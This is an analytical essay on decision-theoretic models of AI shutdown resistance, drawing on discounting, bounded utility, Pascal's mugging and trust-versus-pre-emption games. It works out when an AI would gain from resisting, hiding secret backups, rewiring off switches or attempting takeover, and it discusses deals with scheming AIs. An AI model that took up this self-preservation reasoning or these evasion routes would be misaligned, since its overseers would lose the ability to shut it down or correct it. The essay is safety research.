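Thorstad uses a story about his dog to show how a request can change a preference. When the dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it than not, but once told to drop it, it prefers to drop it and does. An AI could likewise prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down when someone has asked it to. It might care about respecting the request in its own right, or it might take the request as a sign that continuing would go badly.

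How much a shutdown request should change V depends on when people make one. Suppose an AI that cares about human welfare is running a project worth +10, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident worth −5,000. Before any request, V is about 5. The operators would request a shutdown in 90 per cent of cases where an accident is coming and in 1 per cent of other cases. After a request, the chance of an accident rises to about 8 per cent and V falls to about −404, so the AI has a strong reason to stop.

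If the operators also ask for a shutdown in half of the harmless cases, perhaps to save electricity, the same request raises the chance of an accident to only 0.18 per cent. V falls to about 1 but stays positive. An AI can thus have enough evidence from a request to stop in an emergency, but still have a slight reason to resist a routine shutdown. Operators can make the difference clearer by explaining their request. Thorstad expects an AI to be more likely to honour an urgent request backed by good reasons than an unexplained announcement in the middle of a task.

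None of this affects an agent that doesn't care what people know or want. The chess robot would mainly learn from a shutdown request that someone is about to switch it off. Its estimate of p would rise while V stayed the same, so resistance would become more attractive. It would have a reason to stop only if it thought the operator knew something about its chess, such as a fault that was making it lose every game.

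Thorstad accepts that his critics could assume an AI that is largely unconcerned with human preferences, or badly confused about them. But he argues that they would have to defend this assumption, because sometimes failing to do what people want is much less extreme than ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. The off-switch results limit his point, since an AI that cares about people can also override them if it is overconfident or wrong about what is good for them. *The Veto Variable* restricts its argument to agents that regard their goal as settled and see no value in human correction. It accepts that an agent unsure of its goal would prefer to defer, if it is well calibrated and the humans are rational enough.

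### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

If V has no upper limit, it can grow until even a tiny chance of shutdown justifies a large sacrifice. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, a name coined by Yudkowsky. In Bostrom's (2009) version, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, the mugger will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will do so, so on average the deal brings him 100 happy days in return for one. Because Pascal values every extra day equally and has no upper limit on his utility, he hands over the wallet.

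By the same arithmetic, an AI with 1,000 quadrillion games ahead of it would give up to 100 games to remove a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of shutdown. But it must also weigh tiny chances that resisting would lead to disaster. If an attack removed the original risk but created a two-in-10-quadrillion chance of disaster, the AI would lose a net 100 games on average by attacking.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a paperclip maximizer threatened by someone who claims to control an infinite universe and says he will eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it hands over a few resources. The maximizer would comply even if the chance that the threat is credible were only one in a trillion. An AI that reasons this way might attack its operators because of one remote possibility or obey them because of another. However large the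 stakes, its choice depends on small differences between probabilities that nobody can estimate accurately.

Philosophers disagree about whether tiny chances of extreme outcomes should decide what a rational agent does. *Fanaticism* is the view that they should. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it as the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently great good is better than any given good outcome, and a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible disaster is worse than any given bad one. Resisting shutdown could carry a tiny chance of such a disaster, just as shutdown could, so fanaticism doesn't imply that an AI should generally resist.

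*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse problems. An agent that rejects it must turn down trade-offs that seem attractive, and must either rank gambles of identical structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Its choices can also depend on events it cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. For example, if additional value counts for less as the total grows, the worth of an extra benefit today depends on how much good the past contained. Wilkinson's later paper *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends an argument of this kind against objections from Russell and another critic. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) grants that the intuitions against fanaticism are very appealing, but argues that no one can satisfy them in full generality.

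Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* argues that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A *timid* theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. *Summary*, Francis's short guide to the paper, compares timidity to running out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and recklessness to borrowing from a loan shark to pay for a party before you have won the lottery.

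Either recklessness or timidity could make an AI dangerous. A reckless AI might attempt a takeover that would almost certainly fail. A timid AI would reject that gamble, but it might give up a great deal to make its shutdown slightly less likely.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) offers a middle way based on *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. When an agent is already very unsure how good the world will be, this rule can justify many ordinary bets with a higher expected value. However, it never requires a bet that is better only because of a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff.

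A simpler way to avoid drastic precautions is for the AI to ignore every probability below some threshold. It could then leave a small enough chance of shutdown out of its decision while accepting that the chance is above zero. But it would also ignore equally small chances of retaliation, so the threshold would not make it any more cautious about an attack it believed was almost sure to succeed.

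These philosophers ask how an agent ought to choose. Predicting what a given AI will do requires knowing how it actually handles tiny chances, and training may not have given it a method that any of them recommends.

### What a ceiling on utility changes

Designers could also give the AI a bounded utility function, which never rises above a fixed ceiling. For example, let

u = x/(x + 100),

where *x* is the amount of the goal achieved. An amount of 100 has a utility of 0.5, and 10,000 has a utility of 0.99. No amount reaches 1. Compare three options, counting shutdown as zero:

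| Option | Average amount of the goal | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Comply: 95% chance of 100 | 95 | 0.475 |
| Gamble on a takeover: 20% chance of 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.198 |
| Sure protection that leaves 96 | 96 | 0.490 |

An AI that maximized the average amount would gamble on the takeover. The bounded AI would rather comply, because 10,000 is worth less than twice as much to it as 100, but it prefers sure protection to either option.

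The ceiling even makes the AI willing to give up more for protection. To avoid a 5 per cent chance of shutdown, an AI that maximizes the average would give up at most 5 of its 100 units, while the bounded AI would give up about 9.5. This is ordinary risk aversion, because the bounded AI values the first units most and would lose even those in a shutdown.

The difference becomes much larger near the ceiling. Suppose the AI expects a million units and faces a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown. An AI that maximizes the average would give up 1 unit for perfect protection. The bounded AI would give up about 9,900, because losing 1 per cent of its units barely lowers its utility. This is timidity in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. Timidity makes C less of an obstacle to resisting, but it doesn't overcome q. If the protection carried even a two-in-a-million chance of shutdown, the AI would comply.

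A ceiling on utility protects the AI from Pascal's mugger. No reward can add more than 1 to its utility, so a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of the promised reward is worth at most one 10-quadrillionth. Handing over 1 of its 100 units would lower its utility by about 0.0025, far more than that chance is worth.

Whether a ceiling also prevents a desperate gamble depends on what the AI can expect from complying. If the AI is certain to be shut down unless it gambles, complying is worth nothing to it, so a 20 per cent chance of 10,000 units is worth taking. The AI will also gamble if complying offers very little. For example, complying for a 95 per cent chance of 1 unit has an expected utility of about 0.009, compared with 0.1 for gambling on a 20 per cent chance of 100 units.

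The ceiling is also the same for harmless and harmful protection. The AI could spend the 4 units in the table on a backup copy or on an attack that was certain to succeed.

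## Counting what resistance costs

Resisting shutdown takes time that the chess robot could spend on chess. It can also lead technicians to stop replacing broken parts, for example, and then the robot will eventually stop playing. An AI with several goals would have to add up the damage to all of them, including the goal of respecting human wishes that Thorstad describes, if it has one.

### What the AI gives up

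Resisting shutdown usually sets an AI back, but it can also benefit the AI, making C negative. Carey considers an AI whose designers have tried to make it indifferent between running and shutting down, so that V is zero. If avoiding the off button sets this AI back even slightly, it will let people shut it down. But Carey thinks it just as realistic that the AI could gain slightly by putting the button's materials or computing resources to another use, in which case it would resist.

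An AI may lose a great deal if the people who build, power and repair its hardware stop helping. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, measures this dependence by the fraction of its output that an AI could maintain without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If the robot could maintain 90 per cent, it would miss out on 100 of its 1,000 games by losing human support, but removing a 1 per cent chance of shutdown would save it only 10. If it could maintain 99.5 per cent, it would miss out on only 5 games, and resistance could be worthwhile.

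People also use resources that the AI could use itself. Mohseni's formula implies that an AI with no concern for people does better without them once their upkeep takes a larger share of resources than the share of output they add. He expects AI systems to depend less on people as they learn to do all human work and as robots take over the supply chain for computing. He also expects the damage people could do to become a smaller fraction of what a more capable AI produces. He assumes both trends rather than deriving them, and he allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case the dependence could continue. If he is right, the loss of human help will deter future systems less than present ones.

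An AI that takes too much from people can also reduce its own income. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned superintelligence that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. Unrestrained theft drives people away if they can move to a rival AI. If they can't, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, so the AI takes only part of what they make. This gives the AI a reason to keep people alive and working, but a much weaker reason to leave them in charge of an off switch, because disabling the switch would lose it none of that income if people kept working afterward.

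In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs more to lose. They argue that present law puts humans and capable AIs with conflicting goals in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. An AI without rights has "nothing to lose", so the threat of punishment can't deter it. If AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue over basic wrongs, they could profit from trade with people and would forfeit those profits by fighting. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to hire people even for work AIs could do better, because an AI's time would be worth more elsewhere.

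The proposal deters an AI only if the AI expects to keep what it earns and has a use for it. Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans.

In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an earlier post by Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett similarly argued that even an easy takeover can leave an AI worse off, because the AI could instead get rich through trade, compromise and law. Suppose the robot could buy enough computing power to win 950 games, and a takeover that was certain to succeed would bring the total to 1,000. The takeover would add only 50 wins, so it would not be worthwhile if it took 60 games' worth of effort.

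Another commenter thought such an AI would value its peaceful options at close to zero, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. If the robot expected only 50 wins from trading, it would give up as many as 950 to take over. In his reply, Carlsmith repeated a comparison from his earlier report on power-seeking. Most people have little reason to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Barnett and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how well an AI could do without a takeover.

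An AI may also have to work under worse conditions after it has escaped. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith treats the conditions under which the AI must use its power as part of what it wins. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, includes ways of hiding resources among the defences that a drive for self-preservation would produce. But the robot in Omohundro's 2013 post wants to beat good players, and it would have trouble finding any without revealing itself. If it could win only 800 games in hiding, it would lose 200 by escaping, twenty times as many as it would save by removing a 1 per cent danger. (Strictly, it loses these games only if the escape works, so they lower G instead of raising C.) An AI that only wanted to calculate the decimals of pi could work in secret far more easily.

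### How small chances add up

These losses look large beside a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, but an AI that runs for years may face the same small chance every day. This is the best defence of the claim that a small chance can justify drastic action. If the robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of being shut down each day, the chance that it is still running after ten years is

0.999^3,650 ≈ 0.026.

It therefore has about a 97 per cent chance of being shut down within the decade. On average it will run for 974 of the 3,650 days. If it values every day of chess equally, it would give up as many as 2,676 days, more than seven years, for perfect protection from shutdown.

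Many of the shutdowns would come after the robot had played for months or years, so in those cases it would lose less than ten years of chess. Multiplying the 97 per cent by the full ten years, which gives about 3,555 days, therefore overstates the loss.

If the daily chance of shutdown is much smaller, say one in a million, it adds up to about 0.36 per cent over ten years, and the robot loses fewer than 7 days of play on average. It still has a reason to protect itself, but the protection is only worthwhile if it uses up less than a week of chess.

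Any danger that remains after the robot has resisted adds up in the same way. A precaution that cuts the daily chance of shutdown from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent still leaves an 84 per cent chance of shutdown over the decade. The robot might well take it anyway, because it adds about 704 days of play on average.

The calculation also assumes that the daily chance of shutdown never changes. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) points out that models of shutdown often treat this chance as externally fixed, though people's decisions may depend on what they suspect the AI wants. Operators might come to trust a robot that behaves well. If the daily chance started at 0.1 per cent and halved each year, the chance of shutdown over the decade would be about 52 per cent instead of 97 per cent. A plan to replace the robot after two years would raise the chance instead.

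### What patience does to the limit

The robot that would give up seven years of chess cares as much about a game in ten years' time as about one today. Many agents in computer science instead discount the future, multiplying reward by a *discount factor*, γ, below 1 for each step of delay. A γ closer to 1 makes the agent more patient. Saklakov combines discounting with a repeated chance of shutdown, and his formulas give the largest loss an agent would accept to remove the danger.

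In his model, an agent earns a reward *r* at each step for as long as it runs, and *p* is now the chance of shutdown per step. An agent that complies earns r in the first step. It reaches the second step with probability 1 − p, and the reward there counts for γ times as much. Each later reward is therefore worth γ(1 − p) times the one before it, and the total is

r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

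An agent that takes over spends the first step doing so. It earns nothing in that step and loses C. Because a takeover never fails in this model, the agent then earns r in every later step with no danger of shutdown:

−C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr/(1 − γ).

If C is measured in steps of reward, so that r is 1, taking over is better when

C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, the right-hand side is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. With γ at 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance, it is 9 − 5.26 = 3.74. The second agent is ten times as likely to be shut down at each step, but it will give up only about a thirteenth as much to remove that risk, because it discounts later rewards more heavily.

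The table applies the formula to other cases. Each figure is the largest C, in steps of reward, at which a takeover is still worthwhile. Where the figure is negative, the agent complies even if C is zero.

| Chance of shutdown per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.74 | 89.83 | 989.09 |
| 1% | −0.17 | 48.75 | 908.01 |
| 0.1% | −0.91 | 8.01 | 498.75 |
| 0.01% | −0.99 | −0.02 | 89.83 |

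The negative figures arise because the agent earns nothing during the step in which it takes over. When C is zero, the condition simplifies to

p > ((1 − γ)/γ)².

For an agent with γ at 0.99, the chance of shutdown per step must therefore be above about 0.01 per cent (one in 9,800) for taking over to be worth that single lost step. An agent that could take over without missing a step would have no such threshold. Saklakov also suggests ignoring any advantage below 5 per cent of the value of complying, because nobody can estimate an AI's incentives very precisely. This raises the same agent's threshold to about 0.06 per cent.

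These limits show how far Saklakov's phrase "virtually any cost" overstates his result. With γ at 0.99, all the rewards an agent could ever earn are worth only 100 steps of reward today. Even if it were certain to be shut down after the current step, it would give up at most 98 steps of reward to prevent that. In four of the six cases in Saklakov's table, the agent does worse by resisting shutdown.

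The phrase fits an agent that looks much further ahead than the average wait for a shutdown. An agent with γ at 0.99 looks roughly 100 steps ahead, since its whole future is worth 100 steps of reward. If the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per step, the average wait is also about 100 steps, and the agent will give up roughly half of its future's value to avoid it. If γ rises to 0.999 and the chance stays the same, the agent will give up about nine tenths. But if the chance is one in a million per step, even an agent with γ at 0.9999 will give up only 98 steps of reward, about 1 per cent of its future's value. Saklakov's formulas are enough to show how much patience the argument needs, though Thornley has also proved a related result about patience and shutdown.

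The chess robot's patience also determines whether the 97 per cent chance of shutdown over ten years matters. If the robot had a γ of 0.99 per day, a game one year away would be worth less than 3 per cent as much as a game today. It would give up about 8 days of chess to escape the 0.1 per cent daily danger, compared with 2,676 days if it didn't discount.

It is uncertain how patient real systems will be. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task and may not have time to break into other computers, even if they would help. He sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about an unlimited future, though some useful tasks, such as growing a company over five years, need a fairly long view. Training could also produce a longer view by accident, for example if an AI learns an idea of harmlessness that includes preventing harm in the distant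 future.

### How much protection to buy

Saklakov's agent must either take over completely or do nothing, but an AI can usually choose how much to protect itself. How much it should do so depends on what else it could do with the resources. Omohundro calls the rule for such choices the *resource balance principle*, which he mentions in his 2013 post and derives in an earlier talk.

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, imagines two programs that share a fixed amount of memory. More memory makes either program faster, but each extra unit usually helps less than the last. The total running time is lowest when another unit would help both programs equally, because otherwise moving memory to the program that gains more would save time overall. Omohundro applies the same reasoning to the sizes of an animal's heart and lungs and to how long a system should think before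 it acts. At some point, acting has a higher expected utility than further thought. An AI that looks for threats therefore has a reason to stop looking before it has thought of them all.

Self-defence also takes resources from the AI's other work. The chess robot should move computing power from chess to defence only while each extra unit saves more games by preventing shutdown than it would have won if used for chess.

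Suppose that spending *x* units on protection cuts a 1 per cent chance of shutdown to 1% × e^(−x), and that this protection creates no new danger. The first unit brings the chance down to 0.37 per cent, the second to 0.14 per cent and the third to 0.05 per cent. An agent with 10,000 units at stake would lose 100 units on average without protection. If it spends x, its average total loss is

x + 100e^(−x).

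This total is smallest when the next bit of spending saves exactly as much as it uses up, which happens when 100e^(−x) = 1. The agent therefore spends ln 100, or about 4.6 units. It accepts the remaining 0.01 per cent chance of being shut down because reducing it further would use up more than it saved.

An agent with only 50 units at stake loses half a unit on average if it does nothing. Even the first small amount it spent would save only half as much, so it spends nothing.

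With this kind of protection, an agent spends ln(pV) when pV is above 1 and nothing otherwise. An agent with a million units at stake and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown spends about 9.2 units, twice as much as the agent with 10,000, although it has a hundred times as much to lose. If the chance of shutdown is one in a million, an agent spends nothing unless it has more than a million units at stake.

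The exact figures depend on how well the protection works. If each unit were ten times as effective, the agent with 50 units at stake would spend about 0.16 units. An agent with no other use for its spare resources would keep adding protection as long as it helped at all, just as Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps counting. But if an agent has other uses for its resources, a remaining chance of shutdown does not by itself justify spending more.

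### Comparing drastic and modest measures

An AI can't carry out a few per cent of a takeover, so it has to compare such a measure as a whole with the alternatives. Suppose it has 1,000 units at stake and a 5 per cent chance of shutdown. It could make a backup copy or take a drastic step, and neither would provoke a response from its operators.

| Measure | Units given up | Chance of shutdown left | Average loss from shutdown | Net gain over doing nothing |
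|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% | 50 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 1% | 10 | 39 |
| Drastic step | 15 | 0.1% | 1 | 34 |

The backup is the better choice, even though it leaves ten times as much danger as the drastic step. Once the AI has made the backup, the drastic step could save only 9 more units but would use up 15. Someone who compared the drastic step only with doing nothing would conclude that the AI should take it.

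The drastic step beats the backup when the stakes are higher, with V above about 1,556 units. At 2,000 units, the backup gains the AI 79 units and the drastic step 83. But higher stakes also justify further modest precautions, such as a second backup. If that backup used up one more unit and cut the chance of shutdown to 0.2 per cent, the two backups together would gain the AI 94 units, more than the drastic step would.

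How often an AI would turn to drastic measures therefore depends partly on how many modest ones it has. Besides redundant storage, the measures Omohundro lists include stronger hardware, defences against intruders and copies of the whole system. Having copies makes the loss of any one of them matter less, but he expects each copy to go on protecting itself, because it will be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of any other system's. In the notation used here, copies reduce V, but not to zero.

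*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* considers a more ambitious alternative: an AI gaining independence away from Earth. This would change how cooperation compares with confrontation while the AI was still establishing itself, although the AI would still have a reason to avoid shutdown.

A measure that is modest for the AI can still be dangerous for people. Hiding a copy of itself where the operators can't find it would defeat a shutdown as thoroughly as attacking them, and the AI would give up far less to do it. Such modest measures therefore weaken the argument that an AI would attack its operators, but they strengthen the argument that it would resist in some way.

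Operators could provide some of the protection themselves. Suppose they store a copy of the AI, and it believes there is an 80 per cent chance that they would restart it with nothing lost after a shutdown. V then falls from 1,000 to 200. The drastic step would save 9.8 units on average and use up 15, so the AI would no longer take it even if it had no other option. But making its own secret backup would still save 8 units on average and use up only 1. To remove that incentive too, the operators would have to convince the AI that they were at least 97.5 per cent likely to restart it, or make secret copying more difficult.

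## Counting the chance that resistance brings on shutdown

The comparisons of backups and drastic steps so far have left out how the operators might respond. In practice, an attempt to prevent shutdown may fail, and people who discover it may switch the AI off for that reason alone. The chance of shutdown if the AI resists, q, should include both risks.

### What goes into q

Suppose the chess robot has a 1 per cent chance of being unplugged, and it rewires its off switch so that only a tenth of that danger remains. There is a 3 per cent chance that a technician notices the rewiring and, if she does, an 80 per cent chance that she cuts the power to the whole building. The rewiring therefore creates a new danger of 0.03 × 0.8 = 2.4 per cent. Adding the remaining 0.1 per cent from the old danger makes q, the total chance of shutdown, about 2.5 per cent. The robot has made its own shutdown two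 and a half times as likely. The rewiring would have reduced the chance of shutdown only if the chance of the technician noticing had been below about 1.1 per cent.

Nearly all of the new danger is to a robot that nobody was going to unplug. An attempt to resist shutdown can also fail more simply, for instance if the robot cuts the wrong wire and switches itself off.

Violence adds the risk of reprisals. Salib and Goldstein expect that if an AI killed only the chief executive trying to shut it down, it would then face a much broader group of opponents. The law lets companies delete their software, so police and governments would take the company's side. They infer that an AI that attacks at all has good reason to disable its opponents permanently. If they are right, the risk of reprisals makes a limited attack, such as killing one roboticist, a poor choice. It also makes a total attack look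 better by comparison, but a total attack would have to work against everyone who might retaliate.

An AI's chance of resisting successfully depends on its power. Salib and Goldstein set aside systems that people can reliably control and systems that could reliably overpower humanity. Between these extremes is a wide range of AIs that might escape human control but might also lose everything in the attempt.

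### How reliable resistance has to be

Saklakov's repeated model assumes that a takeover always works, but it is easy to add failure. Let *s* be the chance of success, let failure mean shutdown, and set C to zero. As before, the agent earns nothing during the step in which it tries to take over, so trying is worth s × γ/(1 − γ), and complying is still worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). The agent does better to try when

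s > (1 − γ)/(γ(1 − γ(1 − p))).

With γ at 0.99, a successful takeover is worth 99 steps of reward. If the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per step, complying is worth 50.25, so attempting a takeover is better only if s is above 50.25/99, or about 51 per cent. If the chance of shutdown is 0.1 per cent, complying is worth 90.99 and s has to be above about 92 per cent. At 0.01 per cent, complying is worth 99.02, more than even a guaranteed takeover.

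The table gives the lowest chance of success at which an attempt is worthwhile.

| Chance of shutdown per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | never worthwhile | 51% | 9% |
| 0.1% | never worthwhile | 92% | 50% |
| 0.01% | never worthwhile | never worthwhile | 91% |

The smaller the threat of shutdown, the more reliable resistance must be to justify the risk, because an AI that is already fairly safe has more to lose if it fails. With γ at 0.99, a 10 per cent threat justifies resistance that has only a 10 per cent chance of success, but a 0.1 per cent threat does not justify resistance even with a 90 per cent chance of success.

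The entries marked "never worthwhile" depend on the agent giving up a step of reward to take over. If it could take over without missing a step, an agent with γ at 0.99 would need a success rate above 99.02 per cent for the attempt to be worthwhile when the chance of shutdown per step is 0.01 per cent, and above 99.99 per cent when that chance is one in a million. When the chance of shutdown per step is small, the risk of failure the agent can accept is roughly 99 times that chance, or roughly 999 times for an agent with γ at 0.999. Patience therefore considerably strengthens the argument that small chances matter, but the attempt still has to be very safe when the chance is tiny.

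Carlsmith points out that a failed attempt can go unnoticed. This possibility lowers the required success rate, but not by much when the danger is small. Suppose half of all failures go unnoticed, and the AI then returns to complying, having lost one step of reward. With γ at 0.99, the required success rate falls from 51 to 34 per cent when the danger is 1 per cent per step, and from 92 to 85 per cent when it is 0.1 per cent.

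### When the danger depends on the AI's conduct

These calculations hold p fixed, but a visible precaution can raise it. Suppose an agent with a γ of 0.99 faces a 0.1 per cent chance of shutdown per step and can halve the chance that any shutdown attempt works. If nobody notices the precaution, p falls to 0.05 per cent and the agent gains about 4.3 steps of reward. If people notice and become five times as likely to attempt a shutdown, p rises to 0.25 per cent and the agent loses about 10.8 steps. The precaution raises the agent's expected reward only if the chance that people notice is below about 28 per cent.

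Good behaviour can lower the chance of shutdown, which makes a takeover less worthwhile. If 50 steps of compliance would cut the chance of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per step, complying from the start would be worth about 65 steps of reward, compared with 50 if the chance stayed at 1 per cent. A takeover at the start would then need a 66 per cent chance of success to be worth attempting, up from 51 per cent.

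But an AI that was only waiting for a chance to resist would have complied too, and people who realize this may remain just as ready to use the off switch.

p could also fall if an AI became independent in space, a possibility that *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* considers. The AI would depend on Earth for precision parts while it built factories and power supplies there. Open conflict at that stage could bring broad countermeasures when the AI was least able to withstand them, so it would have a reason to cooperate. As it became self-sufficient, people would lose the means to switch it off and p would fall towards zero. The AI would be safe without a fight, but people would have less control over it and no more reason to trust it than before.

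### A game of trust and pre-emption

Saklakov also considers how people would respond to an AI that might turn on them. In his game, people either trust the AI or pre-empt it by trying to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. He mostly ranks the outcomes without giving them numbers, so the numbers below are one set that fits his ranking. The people's payoff is listed first and the AI's second.

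| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| People trust | 10, 50 | −100, 60 |
| People pre-empt | 0, 0 | −20, −10 |

The result depends on how much more the AI would get by fighting people who trust it than by cooperating with them, which here is 60 − 50 = 10. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Saklakov claims that if the AI's gain from fighting is zero or more, no stable peaceful equilibrium exists and the two sides will end up in conflict.

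He is right that trust and cooperation are not an equilibrium when the difference is positive, because the AI would do better to fight, and people who foresee this would pre-empt it. But open conflict need not follow. In the table, an AI that expects people to pre-empt it gets 0 by cooperating and −10 by fighting, so it does better to cooperate. If people expect it to cooperate, they do better to trust it, and the AI then does better to fight. No pair of fixed choices is therefore an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with people trusting the AI half the time and the AI fighting one time in nine. People trust the AI and it cooperates in about 44 per cent of cases.

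Saklakov reaches a more violent conclusion by reasoning that an AI facing pre-emption gains nothing by cooperating, since it will be shut down either way. This reasoning is correct if losing a fight is no worse for the AI than being shut down without one, or if the AI has a good enough chance of winning.

His claim fails when the difference is exactly zero. If fighting people who trusted it also gave the AI a payoff of 50, trust and cooperation would be an equilibrium by the ordinary definition, because neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. That equilibrium would be fragile, because the AI would do just as well by fighting. With the payoffs in the table, people would do better to pre-empt if they thought the chance of a fight was above one in nine.

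A larger difficulty is how the model treats trust. In Saklakov's formulas, an AI that cooperates with people who trust it still faces the same chance of shutdown at every step. If people who trusted it never shut it down, then with γ at 0.99, complying would be worth 100 steps of reward. A takeover would be worth at most 99, even if it were certain to succeed and C were zero, so peace would be an equilibrium. In this model, the AI's only motive for fighting is the chance that people will shut it down. People may have good reasons to keep that option, and a real AI might also gain from taking their computers. But the model does not show that conflict is unavoidable, because people can remove the motive by making shutdown rare enough, about 0.01 per cent per step or less for this agent.

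Saklakov acknowledges that he keeps the AI's incentive fixed even though the prospect of pre-emption would strengthen it. The effect can be large. For an agent with γ at 0.99 and a 40 per cent chance of taking over successfully, the attempt is worth 39.6 steps of reward. At a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, complying is worth 50.25, so the agent complies. If people's growing suspicion raised that chance above about 1.5 per cent, complying would be worth less than 39.6, and their suspicion would cause the takeover attempt they feared.

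For this reason, Saklakov thinks that even if an AI has no motive to fight, people also have to know this, and he argues that checking it could be computationally intractable for a complex system. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* adds that promises may not help much, since people may be unable to commit to continued cooperation, and an AI may be unable to prove that it would not exploit a later opportunity.

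### Making compliance worth more

People could also try to make peace more attractive. In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, people and AIs get 3,000 each if they leave each other alone. A side that attacks a passive opponent gets 5,000 and leaves the opponent with nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. These payoffs already account for the danger of counterattack, so the result depends on the size of that danger. If the danger reduced the value of a one-sided attack to below 3,000, neither side would have a reason to attack an opponent it expected to be peaceful. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs would produce a different game.

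The most direct offer would be a legal right not to be shut down, which lowers p. Salib and Goldstein doubt that it would be enough, because people could still make the AI work entirely for their benefit. The AI will attack unless it gets more than 1,000 from obeying. People must keep more than 3,000 from the arrangement, or they would do better to leave the AI alone, which would expose them to attack. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to share, but not if there is only 3,999.

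The AI also has to believe the right will last. People bear the whole loss when they give up the option of shutdown, so they have a reason to take the right back later. That reason may be stronger if the AI is becoming more powerful, because it will be harder to defeat if they wait.

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. In the model, each exchange brings 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would, in general, only increase the number of exchanges needed. But no number would be enough for an agent that discounts the future too heavily. With a discount factor of γ per exchange, all future trade is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is above 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. A chance of shutdown has the same effect. Even an AI that did not discount would prefer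 trade to a one-sided attack only if its chance of shutdown was below about 0.06 per cent per exchange. Both conditions would be easier to meet if exchanges took seconds.

Bargaining can also avoid a war that would destroy part of what the two sides are fighting over. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would use up 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each more than that. By the same reasoning, an AI with a 5 per cent chance of winning should settle for anything above 4 per cent. But if both sides think they have a 70 per cent chance, each will want at least 56 per cent, and no split can satisfy both. Such disagreements are one reason Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs broad rights to privacy. They also oppose rights to self-improvement and replication,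 because these could upset the balance of power.

Critics worry that rights for AIs would outlaw the off switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and the law has ways to resolve those conflicts, so an AI could have rights and due process while people kept a switch for emergencies. Under such a system, p would stay above zero, but it would depend more on what the AI did and less on its owner's convenience.

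*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) is more pessimistic about present conditions. Even developers do not know what their systems are trying to achieve, and the systems have no reason to believe that people are looking after their welfare and no remedy if people break an agreement with them.

Some researchers propose private deals with AIs instead of new laws. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that deals with schemers, AIs so misaligned that they conspire against people, could help prevent takeover attempts by later, more dangerous AIs. Buck (2025), one of the proposal's authors, says in the summary *Linkpost* that it might make sense to pay schemers to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. An AI able to take over would probably refuse, but a weaker one might have no better option.

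The payment people would have to offer depends on p and q. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units at stake, a 40 per cent chance of shutdown if it complies and a 30 per cent chance if it resists. Resisting is worth 100 units more, so people would have to offer more than 100 units for complying, to be paid whether or not they then shut the AI down. If the AI thought there was only an even chance that people would pay, they would have to offer more than 200. An AI that admits to scheming also gives people a strong reason to shut it down, so the payment has to make up for that added risk. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that an AI might avoid thinking about the offer unless it could do so in private.

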